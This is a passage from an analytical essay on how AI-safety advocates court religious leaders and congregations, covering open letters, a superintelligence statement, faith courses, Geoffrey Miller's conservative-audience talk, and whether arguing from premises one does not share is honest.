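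Conservative and Christian outlets emphasised the letter's praise for Trump. Fox News reported that evangelical leaders had praised his leadership on AI while cautioning him to develop it responsibly. The Christian Post's headline, *Evangelicals dub Trump AI president, call for advisory council*, did not mention uncontrollable machines. The praise may have made the letter easier for Trump's supporters to accept, but it also gave editors a more entertaining story than the warning.

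There is little sign that Trump set up a council in response. Perrigo noted that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was warning that regulation would threaten America's lead over China, and that many of his colleagues dismissed the idea that AI might escape human control.

The letter gained more signatories, including Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God in the United States. The web page invited other Christian leaders to sign, and by January 2026 it listed 32 people, which is few for an appeal on behalf of "Christian leaders of the USA". Nine of them gave a role in Rodriguez's organisation or in the Assemblies of God. Others described themselves simply as a Christian and father, or a retired English vicar.

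### The superintelligence statement and the New Orleans declaration

Moore soon signed a stronger statement, the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement had almost 65,000 signatures, according to the institute's newsletter announcing it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists three religious figures among the notable signatories: Moore, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

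Moore's comment for the release repeated the sentence about uncontrollable machines from the letter to Trump almost word for word. He then called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". In five months he had gone from requesting a council to supporting a prohibition. This change may not be a result of outreach, since he had already rejected such machines in May and may only have been more tactful when writing to a president he hoped to influence.

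Kim's comment was milder. He warned against racing to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters" and said that people should use AI to relieve suffering. Neither he nor Moore mentioned extinction, which comes last in the release's list of dangers, after lost jobs, lost freedoms, lost dignity and threats to national security. People who signed the text may be worried about only one of these dangers.

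The next day both men signed the Rome joint statement, which calls for AI to stay under human control. Christian Daily International reported that Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition also signed, and EPPC (2025) announced the signatures of two Catholic conservatives, Ryan Anderson and Carter Snead. The Rome text does not call for a prohibition, so Anderson's signature is not evidence that he would support one. One of the roughly 40 participants told Deseret News, for *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025), that in his experience multifaith statements have "a disproportionate influence", though he had just helped to produce one.

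Moore's next big project, a summit in Athens in May 2026, had a different emphasis. According to Church News, its organisers wanted AI companies to make their systems reflect the positive impact of religion accurately. Doing everything the organisers asked would not by itself prevent a company from losing control of a superintelligence.

Meanwhile the institute was building a broader coalition. In January 2026 it held a meeting in New Orleans. Richardson, communications director of the G20 Interfaith Forum, took part and describes the meeting in *Keep the Future Human*. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told the meeting that companies had stopped building tools to help people and were in a "race to replace" them. He also said that 95% of Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated. This figure probably comes from an institute poll in which only 5% supported the current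 unregulated development of AI. But the other 95% includes people with no opinion, and in YouGov's poll that spring about 75% of Americans wanted more regulation.

The participants discussed wealth and power, human dignity, and privacy and freedom. They called religious communities essential partners because people trust them, but said many feel unprepared to deal with AI. They recommended listening to believers' worries about young people, jobs and powerlessness. That approach fits the polls and church statements better than a lecture on extinction would.

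The meeting produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the institute published in March in a release by Hardin, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). Its preamble says that the race to replace people endangers childhood, family, faith and community, as well as jobs and national security. Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association endorsed the declaration, as did trade unions and the Institute for Family Studies.

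The Future of Life Institute published a poll, *New Poll* (2026), with the declaration. More than eight in ten of the 1,004 likely voters surveyed supported human oversight of AI. But the interviews took place on 19 and 20 February, before the declaration came out, so the poll cannot show whether the declaration persuaded anyone.

### Courses for churches and mosques

The programme closest to ordinary worshippers is a pair of courses, one for evangelical churches and one for mosques. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, runs it with AI and Faith, a network of scholars and technologists, and the Future of Life Institute funds it. IST said in *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) that the courses would begin with non-denominational churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, because these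 areas have both large religious communities and big technology companies.

Outreach groups have recruited religious insiders to advise them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) lists Vincent Bacote of Wheaton College and Jawad Khaki of the IMAN Center, a Muslim centre near Seattle that also tried out the materials. Another member, Riki Parikh, works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which is assembling its own coalition of clergy. The Alliance's *Faith Leaders for Secure AI* pitches the coalition with the line "Pulpits reach where policy can't".

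By November 2026 both courses were available free through *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, a project of AI and Faith and IST. Each has five units. The course for churches takes a group five to ten hours, and the one for mosques takes seven and a half to ten. Christians get a study guide and videos that approach ethical questions through scripture, while Muslims get a handbook and slides. The project worked with eight local partners, including Lake Avenue Church in Pasadena, Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland and Zaytuna College, a Muslim college in Berkeley.

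The organisers do not tell participants what to conclude. In the last unit each group decides how to apply what it has learned, and the organisers expect members to disagree. This makes the course easier to offer in a politically mixed church. It also makes success harder to define, because someone could understand all five units and still oppose a pause in AI development.

The five-week course might also lead congregations toward private habits, such as putting their phones away, and away from policy. Two of its organisers reported on the Washington meeting in *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026). They had discussed the encyclical's idea of "digital sobriety", or restraint in using technology, at the meeting. They saw Christian and Muslim parallels and welcomed the shared vocabulary, but warned that the idea treats AI as a personal choice when it calls for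 national and global decisions.

The organisers used feedback from the pilot sites to decide how long each session should be. There seems to be no published count of participants and no survey of their views before and after the course.

Even a good survey could have reliably detected only a large effect at this scale. Suppose that 20 people at each of eight sites took the course, and that researchers compared these 160 people with 160 others from eight similar congregations. With the same modest correlation of 0.05 between members of one congregation, each group of 160 would provide about as much information as 82 unrelated people. The study would reliably detect only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more in support for a law. If the researchers also asked everyone's views beforehand, and people's earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7, the figure would fall to about 16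 points, which is still far larger than the effect of most messages.

### AI companies approach the same leaders

Like safety groups, Anthropic has sought out clergy. The company says it has met scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* (2026). Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, attended one of these meetings with Christians from several denominations. Staff first explained the company's models in plain language, and the visitors then gave feedback on questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Sullivan was impressed by how seriously the staff took the discussion.

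Anthropic and OpenAI also sent people to New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint representatives took part, and that the organisers want to agree on principles that companies will follow. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who helps lead the effort, said, "Regulation can't keep up with this." In *The AI Wisdom Gap*, she and her colleague Al Marzouqi argue that the real question is who determines the values in AI systems.

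The companies and the safety groups are asking religious leaders for different things. A company wants advice on what values its machine should have, and assumes that it will build the machine. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition. A bishop could help with both, but after a day discussing Claude's character with friendly engineers, he may be less inclined to think that they should stop. Or he might come away more worried, having heard from them how little they understand. Dylan Baker, an AI researcher quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, objects that such meetings skip the question of "whether we want to be building these things at all". Boyd, the Future of Life Institute's liaison, thought the companies' interest was partly public relations and partly earnest.

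Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who studies Catholic social thought, told The Korea Times that AI tends to mix different traditions until none of them makes sense. Multifaith declarations run a similar risk. A text that Hindus, Baptists and trade unions can all sign is unlikely to contain the argument about providence that a particular Baptist needs to hear.

### Why signatures say little about congregations

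Organisers seldom publish a list of those who refused to sign, so the signatures alone don't show how receptive religious leaders are. Three evangelical leaders agreeing would suggest an easy audience if the institute had approached five and a hard one if it had approached a hundred, but the published list would be the same.

The signatories also overlap, as the guests at the Rome and Athens summits did. Moore or his organisation signed the letter to Trump, the Statement on Superintelligence, the Rome statement and the New Orleans declaration.

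Clay's signature on the letter shows that the head of the Assemblies of God was comfortable asking for a council in public, which is useful to anyone writing to one of the denomination's pastors. The signature does not bind its adherents, of whom there are about three million in the United States, or show that they have heard of the letter or agree with it.

To find out whether these programmes had outcomes, researchers would need other evidence:

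| Programme | Output | Evidence of an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Trump | 32 names by January 2026 | A council whose founders say the letter influenced them |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Signatures from Moore, Kim and Benanti | More support for a prohibition among church members randomly chosen to hear about the signatures |
| Grants to religious groups | Sixteen projects | Polls of members before and after, compared with groups that narrowly missed a grant |
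| Church and mosque courses | Two five-unit courses | Questionnaires before and after, compared with congregations on a waiting list |

The comparison groups matter because opinion may be shifting anyway. Joseph Hutchinson's congregation in South Carolina was already asking him about AI, apparently without prompting from any outreach programme. If a course had started there that autumn, its organisers could easily have attributed the congregation's anxiety to the course.

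The nearest thing to a political outcome is the 2025 defeat of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Jones recounts that Kim's association and other faith groups, including Salguero's coalition and Mormon Women for Ethical Government, wrote to Senate leaders opposing the ban. The Institute for Family Studies published a poll in which Americans opposed it by three to one, and the broadcaster Steve Bannon put pressure on senators. The Senate then voted almost unanimously to remove the ban.

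Religious conservatives were on the winning side, but it is uncertain how much they contributed. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general also opposed the ban on state AI laws, and the vote was so lopsided that it would have gone the same way without any one group. The campaign also does not show that outreach about extinction works. A senator could vote to keep state AI laws because they protected children from chatbots or musicians from imitation, and the Institute for Family Studies wanted states to protect families for its own reasons.

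## Should advocates argue in religious terms?

Most outreach groups ask religious conservatives to support limits on AI but say little about extinction. An advocate who also wants them to take the risk of extinction seriously has to decide how much to argue from their religious beliefs. People in the AI safety community disagree about this, partly because "arguing in religious terms" can mean several things.

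### Four practices

An advocate who wants to tailor the extinction argument to believers could do at least four things:

- Use familiar language. The speaker makes the same argument, with premises 1 to 5 unchanged, but compares a superintelligence to an idol or the Tower of Babel instead of talking about misaligned objectives.
- Stress nearer harms. The speaker talks mainly about things the audience already worries about, such as children, marriage and jobs, and says little or nothing about extinction.
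- Borrow premises. The speaker argues from beliefs he doesn't hold, as when an atheist tells Baptists that Genesis requires them to support a treaty.
- Support believers who make their own case. The advocate provides facts, money or a platform, and a pastor argues from what he himself believes.

A single talk or article can combine several of these four practices. William Jones's article for Adventists, for example, used familiar language and stressed nearer harms. But the usual objections to tailoring apply much more strongly to some of the practices than to others. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

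| Objection | Familiar language | Nearer harms | Borrowed premises | Believers' own case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes a partisan issue | Minor | Serious if the speaker blames the other party | Minor | Depends on the believer's politics |
| Other allies take offence | Minor | Serious if the speaker attacks them | Moderate, since it can look cynical | Minor, since people expect a pastor to sound like one |
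| The audience takes AI risk less seriously | Moderate if the comparison is forced | Minor | Serious | Minor |
| Faith gets mixed up with evidence | Moderate, since some listeners take metaphors literally | Minor | Moderate | Moderate, since support may not depend on the evidence |
| The speaker deceives the audience | Minor if the metaphor is clear | Moderate if the speaker hides the main reason | Serious without disclosure | Minor if the believer discloses any funding |

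### Geoffrey Miller at the National Conservatism Conference

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who has warned about AI for years, spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He published the full text in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025). He wrote that he went because Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, yet most AI safety advocates leaned left and were ignoring possible allies on the right. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including Trump administration staff. Priests, ministers and rabbis gave blessings, and Miller thought most of the audience would call themselves Christian. He wanted to start from the beliefs and values his listeners already had.

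Miller told them that superintelligence was "a false god" and would ruin five things they cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with the risk of extinction and argued in secular terms. He said that nobody understands how the best AI systems work inside and that the heads of the leading companies have warned of extinction. He compared building a superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with the whole species, and said people in the field disagree only about whether the revolver holds one round or five.

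He then dropped the subject. Many people he talks to seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, he explained, because they find it too speculative or too distant. He spent the rest of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived:

- AI tutors would teach children the secular, left-wing values of the San Francisco Bay Area.
- Machines would take every job, including any new ones, and families would live on welfare that AI companies might one day stop paying for. Miller compared the machines to immigrants who would never assimilate.
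- Young people used to artificial boyfriends and girlfriends would find no human good enough to marry.
- People in the technology industry, most of whom he described as atheists, would worship the machine in place of God.

Miller asked for an immediate worldwide halt to superintelligence development. He wanted strict laws and treaties, but also a campaign to treat anyone building it as evil. He told listeners who worried about China that two countries racing toward the same cliff can both stop, and that neither would be tempted to cheat once it understood that building the machine in secret would be suicide. This reply depends on both governments accepting premises 3 and 4, which is a lot to assume, but it addresses the reason Joseph Hutchinson, the Baptist pastor in South Carolina, gave for not slowing down.

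Miller considered the talk "pretty successful". He got good questions, conservative media followed up, and he gave a short interview to Steve Bannon's programme, War Room. He also found his many conversations over the three days very helpful for learning which arguments work on conservatives, nationalists and Christians, but he did not report which ones do.

The reception of Miller's talk is decent evidence that influential conservatives will listen to someone who wants to stop superintelligence, but weak evidence that he persuaded them. Nobody polled the audience, and people who find a talk silly rarely stay to discuss it with the speaker. Some listeners probably arrived suspicious of AI, since other speakers also attacked it, including Senator Josh Hawley over unemployment. And because Miller made five arguments, a warm reception can't show which ones worked.

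His remark that people shrug at extinction deserves more weight because it is unwelcome news for him. He puts the chance that superintelligence would soon wipe out humanity at well over 50%, so he would presumably have liked to spend the whole talk on that risk.

### Does tailoring make AI a partisan issue?

Miller posted the text of the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI extinction risk. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer, had expected to like it because he approved of appealing to conservatives through language and values they appreciate. But he thought much of the talk was "demonizing anyone associated with building AI". Miller had listed rationalists, the community around LessWrong, among the people who would make a god of AI. Sotala expected sympathetic listeners to end up distrusting many of the people who had put the most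 work into understanding how to make AI safe.

Miller replied that laws and treaties would not stop AI companies in time, and that moral stigma was the main power the public had. He thought technical safety research would not slow the companies down, and that they often used it to look responsible. So he did not much mind being accused of insulting some safety researchers.

Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, also favoured social consequences for people responsible for building superintelligence, but he objected to stigmatising everyone "associated" with it. That word could cover people who design self-driving cars or are trying to stop the race. Miller largely agreed. He did not object to narrow systems, and he advises a company that makes an AI matchmaking app. The disagreement was about whom to blame, and it would have come up even if Miller had not mentioned God.

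Sotala's other objection was that Miller had said he didn't want AI to become a partisan issue and had then blamed liberals for it. A liberal who read the talk might conclude that AI was a good way to defeat conservatives, or start to favour it just because conservatives hated it. Miller answered that he wanted arguments that would appeal about equally to people with different values. He talks to conservatives about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage, and would talk to liberals about the gap between AI trillionaires and everyone who had lost their job.

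This reply is inadequate because other audiences can also hear the talk. The conference puts its talks on YouTube, and Miller himself posted this one where secular readers would find it. The reply also doesn't explain why he needed to attack liberals at all. Sotala suggested that Miller could have made the point about marriage by saying that even liberals, who don't usually talk about the sanctity of marriage, had begun to worry about people preferring chatbots to human partners, and that the two sides agreed on this issue. That version appeals to the same conservative value without giving liberals a reason to object.

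One participant defended Miller, saying he had argued for an idea that came from the AI safety community and had made it easier for researchers such as Nate Soares to speak to conservatives. The same participant thought advocates should build ties with several communities at once, starting with specific things companies do that each community dislikes, such as mass surveillance or putting huge data centres in rural towns. A campaign with ties to several communities would be harder to dismiss as belonging to one party.

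Partisanship would do harm because AI still divides the parties far less than climate change does. Talking to evangelicals about marriage or idolatry does little to widen the partisan gap, but telling them that their political enemies are building an idol could widen it a lot. Believers who make their own case can also widen it. For example, the 2025 letter in which two evangelical leaders told Trump that God had put him in office probably didn't persuade the liberals who read it.

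### A worked example of gains and losses

How much a backlash matters depends on its size and on how many people hear the message. Take 1,000 people, of whom 300 are religious conservatives. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a tailored message raises support for a law by 6 points among the 300 and lowers it by 3 points among the other 700. If everyone hears it, the change in the number of supporters is:

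300 × 0.06 − 700 × 0.03 = 18 − 21 = −3

The message gains 18 supporters among religious conservatives but loses 21 among everyone else, so the campaign ends up with three fewer, even though the gain in percentage points was twice the loss. If only a third of the others hear the message, the loss falls to 7 and the campaign has a net gain of 11.

With these figures, the message does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 86% of the others hear it (18 ÷ 21). A sermon in one church would reach far fewer than that, but a speech that journalists quote might not, at least among people who follow the subject closely.

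Advocates can control a message's wording more easily than who hears it. Suppose that leaving out the attacks on liberals cut the loss among the 700 from 3 points to 1 and the message persuaded the 300 just as well. The campaign would then gain 11 supporters even if everyone heard it (18 − 7). It would gain the same number by keeping the harsher version from two-thirds of the 700.

Six points is also optimistic. The average climate message gains about 2.3 points, or about 7 supporters among 300 people. Losing 3 points among a third of the others would cancel that out. Experiments on moral reframing also found that a wrong guess about what people value can backfire, so a religious argument might fail to gain support among religious conservatives, or even lose it.

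Counting supporters leaves out how much each of them matters. Eighteen churchgoers who vote in Republican primaries may influence a Republican senator more than 21 people who would never vote for him. But if the people who take offence include some who work on AI safety full-time, the count understates the loss.

### The chatbot Antichrist

A less careful attempt at tailoring the argument appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The poster, an agnostic who had grown up Christian, remembered the Antichrist as a figure in Revelation who claims to be Jesus, and thought that casting unaligned AI in that role would be a quick way to win Christians over to regulation. The poster used Character.AI, a service for making chatbots, to build one that fit that description, put it on a website, and tried to interest the Vatican in warning priests about it. In the forum post, the poster also asked Christian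 readers to alert their pastors.

A Catholic who had grown up evangelical replied that if this had been their first introduction to AI risk, they would have been less likely to take the subject seriously. The argument seemed a stretch to this reader, because anyone can claim to be Jesus and a chatbot's claim is no more convincing than a person's. It also sounded like a conspiracy theory or the beginning of a cult. The reader wrote that some evangelicals are drawn to such things, but more are wary because they have seen people in their own churches match Revelation to the news and know how that tends to turn out.

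The reader's second reason was moral. People shouldn't try to steer religious beliefs they don't share in directions that suit them, unless they are trying to convince others of what they think is true. Doing so seemed dishonest to the reader, and the most thoughtful Christians, whom advocates should most want to persuade, would notice.

Other Christians in the thread were also doubtful. One said that believers who study the end times already have detailed views, often about a battle between God and a very personal Satan, and that a killer AI would seem to them more like a meteor than like Satan. Another thought the order was wrong, because most people, Christians included, don't yet believe that superhuman AI is a credible threat and so won't consider whether it could be the Antichrist. The creator thanked the first critic and promised to think seriously about dropping the idea.

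The word "antichrist" appears only in the letters of John, not in Revelation. Many Christians identify the Antichrist with the beast of Revelation 13, but a pastor would notice if an argument attributed the word to Revelation, and would probably trust the rest of the argument less.

A few forum comments can't show how Christians in general would react, especially since Christians who read that forum are hardly typical. But linking AI to prophecy doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. Hutchinson preached about AI and Revelation to a congregation that had asked him about it, and apparently nobody accused him of starting a cult. He believed what he was saying and had served that church for years, whereas the website's creator argued from a premise they didn't hold and had used a chatbot service to build the evidence for it.

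### Would religion spoil the argument?

Some people who worry about AI want to keep the subject away from religion. In a 2023 forum thread, somebody asked why researchers who say they want to align AI with human values ignore the values of the roughly 80% of people who belong to organised religions. One person replied that most of these researchers are secular and that religious people had shown little interest in AI safety, but also argued for keeping the subjects apart. Mixing them could lead people to look to AI for the meaning of their lives, which might distort their forecasts, and would make it easier for critics to dismiss the forecasts as a substitute for religion.

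The questioner answered that religious leaders would soon preach about AI anyway, and that researchers would be caught off guard if they had no idea what those leaders were likely to say. The prediction was right, since by 2026 a pope had written an encyclical about AI, and churches and mosques were holding courses on it. Religious communities will discuss AI whether or not safety researchers take part.

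Critics have compared the case for AI risk to religion without any religious outreach to prompt them. *The AI messiah* (Briggs 2022) describes an imaginary man who says that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years or 200, and that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare well and will all die if they don't. Briggs claims that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment have the same form. He gives the AI claim almost no weight because humanity has heard many such claims and all of them so far have been wrong. He doesn't think surveys of experts should change this, because believers in earlier prophecies also trusted the elites of their own movements.

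Readers challenged Briggs's comparison. One suggested comparing the warnings about AI to those of a physicist in 1942 who says atomic weapons are coming but can't say when, or to the reports an Aztec ruler receives in 1519 of strangers in giant boats. The ruler's priests had a terrible record of prediction, but the strangers were real and destroyed his civilisation. The same reader added that people in a messianic religion know what their god wants, whereas the worry about AI is that nobody can be sure what it will aim for. Another reader asked what Briggs would think if praying to the approaching god already worked, worked better every year, and had made some people billions of dollars.

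Briggs still thought the messianic claims were very likely wrong. But he later added that people from cultures shaped by Christianity, Judaism or Islam may just use such stories to express their fears about AI, and that nobody should conclude from this that AI is safe. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the same forum, also criticizes the way people talk about apocalyptic AI, but argues that the subject can be separated from religious narratives and that the risk is real.

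The comparison with failed prophecies is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it can't replace that check. The record of such predictions is also biased, because if a prediction of total extinction came true, nobody would be left to count it.

Outreach can make the problem worse, depending on how advocates do it. A researcher can use the example of an idol to explain premise 2 to a congregation without changing any forecast, just as an epidemiologist can ask pastors to recommend a vaccine without changing any figures. Forecasts are more at risk when advocates borrow religious premises, because they then choose claims by how well they move an audience, and may come to believe a claim after repeating it for long enough.

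Believers who oppose superintelligence for their own religious reasons want the same law for now as people persuaded by premise 3, but an advocate shouldn't count on the alliance lasting if the evidence changes. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, someone persuaded by premise 3 would reconsider, while someone who considers it a false god would presumably still oppose it.

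Religious language can also introduce an assumption that weakens the argument. One of Briggs's readers recommended the historian Thomas Moynihan's distinction between a religious apocalypse, in which God is in control, and a secular risk that only humans can stop. A speaker who uses the language of Revelation to make AI frightening may remind listeners that God wins in the end, and so lead them to doubt premise 5. A critic made a related point to Peter Wyg, that too many effective altruists treat a philosophical disagreement about providence as a problem of messaging.

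### Honesty and reasoning from conjecture

The philosopher John Rawls thought a speaker could honestly argue from premises he doesn't hold, but only under certain conditions. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he called this reasoning from conjecture. The speaker starts from what he believes, or guesses, are another person's basic doctrines, and tries to show that, despite what that person might think, those doctrines allow them to accept a reasonable political view. Rawls required conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative", and the speaker must openly explain what he is trying to do and say that he doesn't assert the premises himself.

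Rawls was concerned with how believers could come to accept the basic principles of a liberal democracy, such as toleration, so applying his idea to a law on AI extends it. He also thought people could bring religious doctrines into political debate at any time, provided that somebody in due course gave sufficient political reasons for the same conclusion. He thought the abolitionists and the civil rights movement had met this condition, despite their religious arguments. Advocates of AI safety should find it easy to meet, since preventing everyone's death is a reason that people of any faith or none can share.

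Conjecture suits the belief that God would not allow extinction. Suppose an atheist is talking to a Presbyterian who holds it. He could proceed like this:

1. He says that he doesn't believe in God, that he thinks humanity could die out, and that he would like her to support a law.
2. He describes her belief as he understands it, and asks whether he has it right.
3. He reminds her that in the Westminster Confession God works through human actions, and suggests that she could trust him and still support precautions.
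4. He asks what he has missed.

He has told her nothing he thinks is false, and she can reject his reading of the Confession knowing who offered it and why.

Miller's talk did not meet this standard. He introduced himself, accurately, as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. But he also said that people should treat AI developers as "apostates to our faith", and listeners would naturally have assumed that he was religious. A commenter on the published text asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism, and said that pretending to would be disrespectful and manipulative. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic. He accepted modest forms of genetic selection, he said, but opposed the wish to replace humans with machines. That opposition is clearly sincere and justifies most of what he said about transhumanism, but it doesn't justify the word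 "our". He could have said that even an agnostic can recognise a false god, which might have been just as effective.

Familiar language can also mislead when listeners take it literally. Miller warned of companies summoning "the most dangerous demons the world has ever seen". He presumably meant this as a metaphor, but many conservative Christians believe in demons, and at least one reader of Ozy Brennan's already suspected that some chatbots were possessed. A speaker who knows this and doesn't clarify the metaphor is relying on listeners' belief in demons without admitting it.

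Advocates can honestly stress nearer harms, since every speaker has to choose what to talk about, but their honesty becomes doubtful when the harm they describe would not justify the policy they request. A parent who backs age limits on chatbots after hearing about teenage suicides has heard the relevant reason, even if the speaker cares more about extinction. But if the speaker wants her to back a worldwide ban on superintelligence, he should tell her his main reason for it. Miller did better on this point because he raised extinction first and openly explained why he was moving on.

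Advocates also have to get their facts right. Miller told his audience that big AI companies want people to have their most intimate relationships with AI. Sotala didn't think this was true of most of them. When OpenAI released a less emotional model, he said, it had seemed surprised by how attached users were to an older one. After another reader brought up Meta, he conceded that the description partly fitted Meta and xAI.

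Miller also claimed that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think it is to doom humanity. A commenter who was glad he had given the talk replied that thousands of people who build these systems know them well and keep building them. Miller then narrowed the claim to people who know about AI *risk*. The commenter pointed out that people who are already worried tend to read more about the risk, so the reading may not have caused the worry. A conference audience or a congregation mostly can't catch such mistakes the way forum readers could, so a speaker there needs to be more careful.

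### Outsiders, insiders and trust

Schwartzman (2012), in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, developed Rawls's idea of conjecture and defended it against the charges that the speaker is insincere, practises cultural imperialism, and lacks the authority to interpret someone else's beliefs. A speaker who admits that he is an atheist largely answers the charge of insincerity, because he isn't pretending to be anything else. Conjecture also seems less imperialist than telling believers that their starting points are wrong, which is the usual alternative.

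Authority is harder to establish. Schwartzman suggests that speakers can describe their scholarly credentials, but few AI researchers have studied any theology. They can at least ask a believer to check the argument first, which would have caught the mistake about Revelation.

A speaker who argues honestly from a religion he doesn't share may still seem insincere. In *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, Stevens and Clayton agree with Rawls about what sincere conjecture requires but doubt that it will persuade many people. Listeners may think that an outsider will read scripture with a bias toward the conclusion he wants, and they may find it arrogant for him to explain their own religion to them. Disclosing his disbelief can make things worse, since a speaker who says that he thinks a belief is false, but that it supports his policy, may appear to be humouring people he considers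 foolish. Stevens and Clayton conclude that believers should usually make the religious case to other members of their own faith.

Wong (2019), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, is more optimistic. He thinks outsiders can avoid seeming disingenuous if they disclose their beliefs and are willing to change their minds. His example is Bernie Sanders, a secular Jew and left-wing senator, who spoke to about 12,000 people at Liberty University, an evangelical school, in September 2015. Sanders quoted Matthew and Amos to argue that Christians should find extreme inequality intolerable, and admitted he was no expert on the Bible. Wong accepts that a short speech was unlikely to change most students' conservative views, but a number of them appreciated Sanders's sincerity, and some became supporters.

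This evidence has the same weakness as Miller's account of his own talk, since reporters are more likely to quote a student who changed his mind than one who was bored. Stevens and Clayton also suspect that Sanders benefited from the historical ties between Judaism and Christianity, and that a Muslim or an atheist would have seemed more biased. Most AI safety advocates are closer to the atheist's position than to Sanders's.

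Stevens and Clayton admit that whether insiders or outsiders persuade better is an empirical question. Nobody has answered it for AI, and the evidence from other subjects is mixed. But there are also reasons besides persuasion to let believers make the argument. An outsider arguing in religious terms would have to disclose that he doesn't share the faith, and he is more likely to misread its scriptures.

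However, Stevens and Clayton accept that an outsider may do better where believers would risk being ostracised or branded heretics for speaking up. A Southern Baptist pastor could face something like that for saying that God might let humanity die out. An atheist could say it without that risk, but would probably convince nobody.

Stevens and Clayton also think that society should compensate believers if this work falls on them unequally. That supports giving grants to religious groups, but advocates then have a duty to disclose the funding too. A congregation is entitled to know that a secular campaign paid for its course on AI, for the same reason it is entitled to know that a visiting speaker is an atheist.

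Supporting believers also means giving up control of what they say. A Baptist may decide that chatbots matter more than extinction, or that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. If advocates keep funding only the pastors who agree with them, congregations will have good reason to suspect that their pastors are speaking for someone else.
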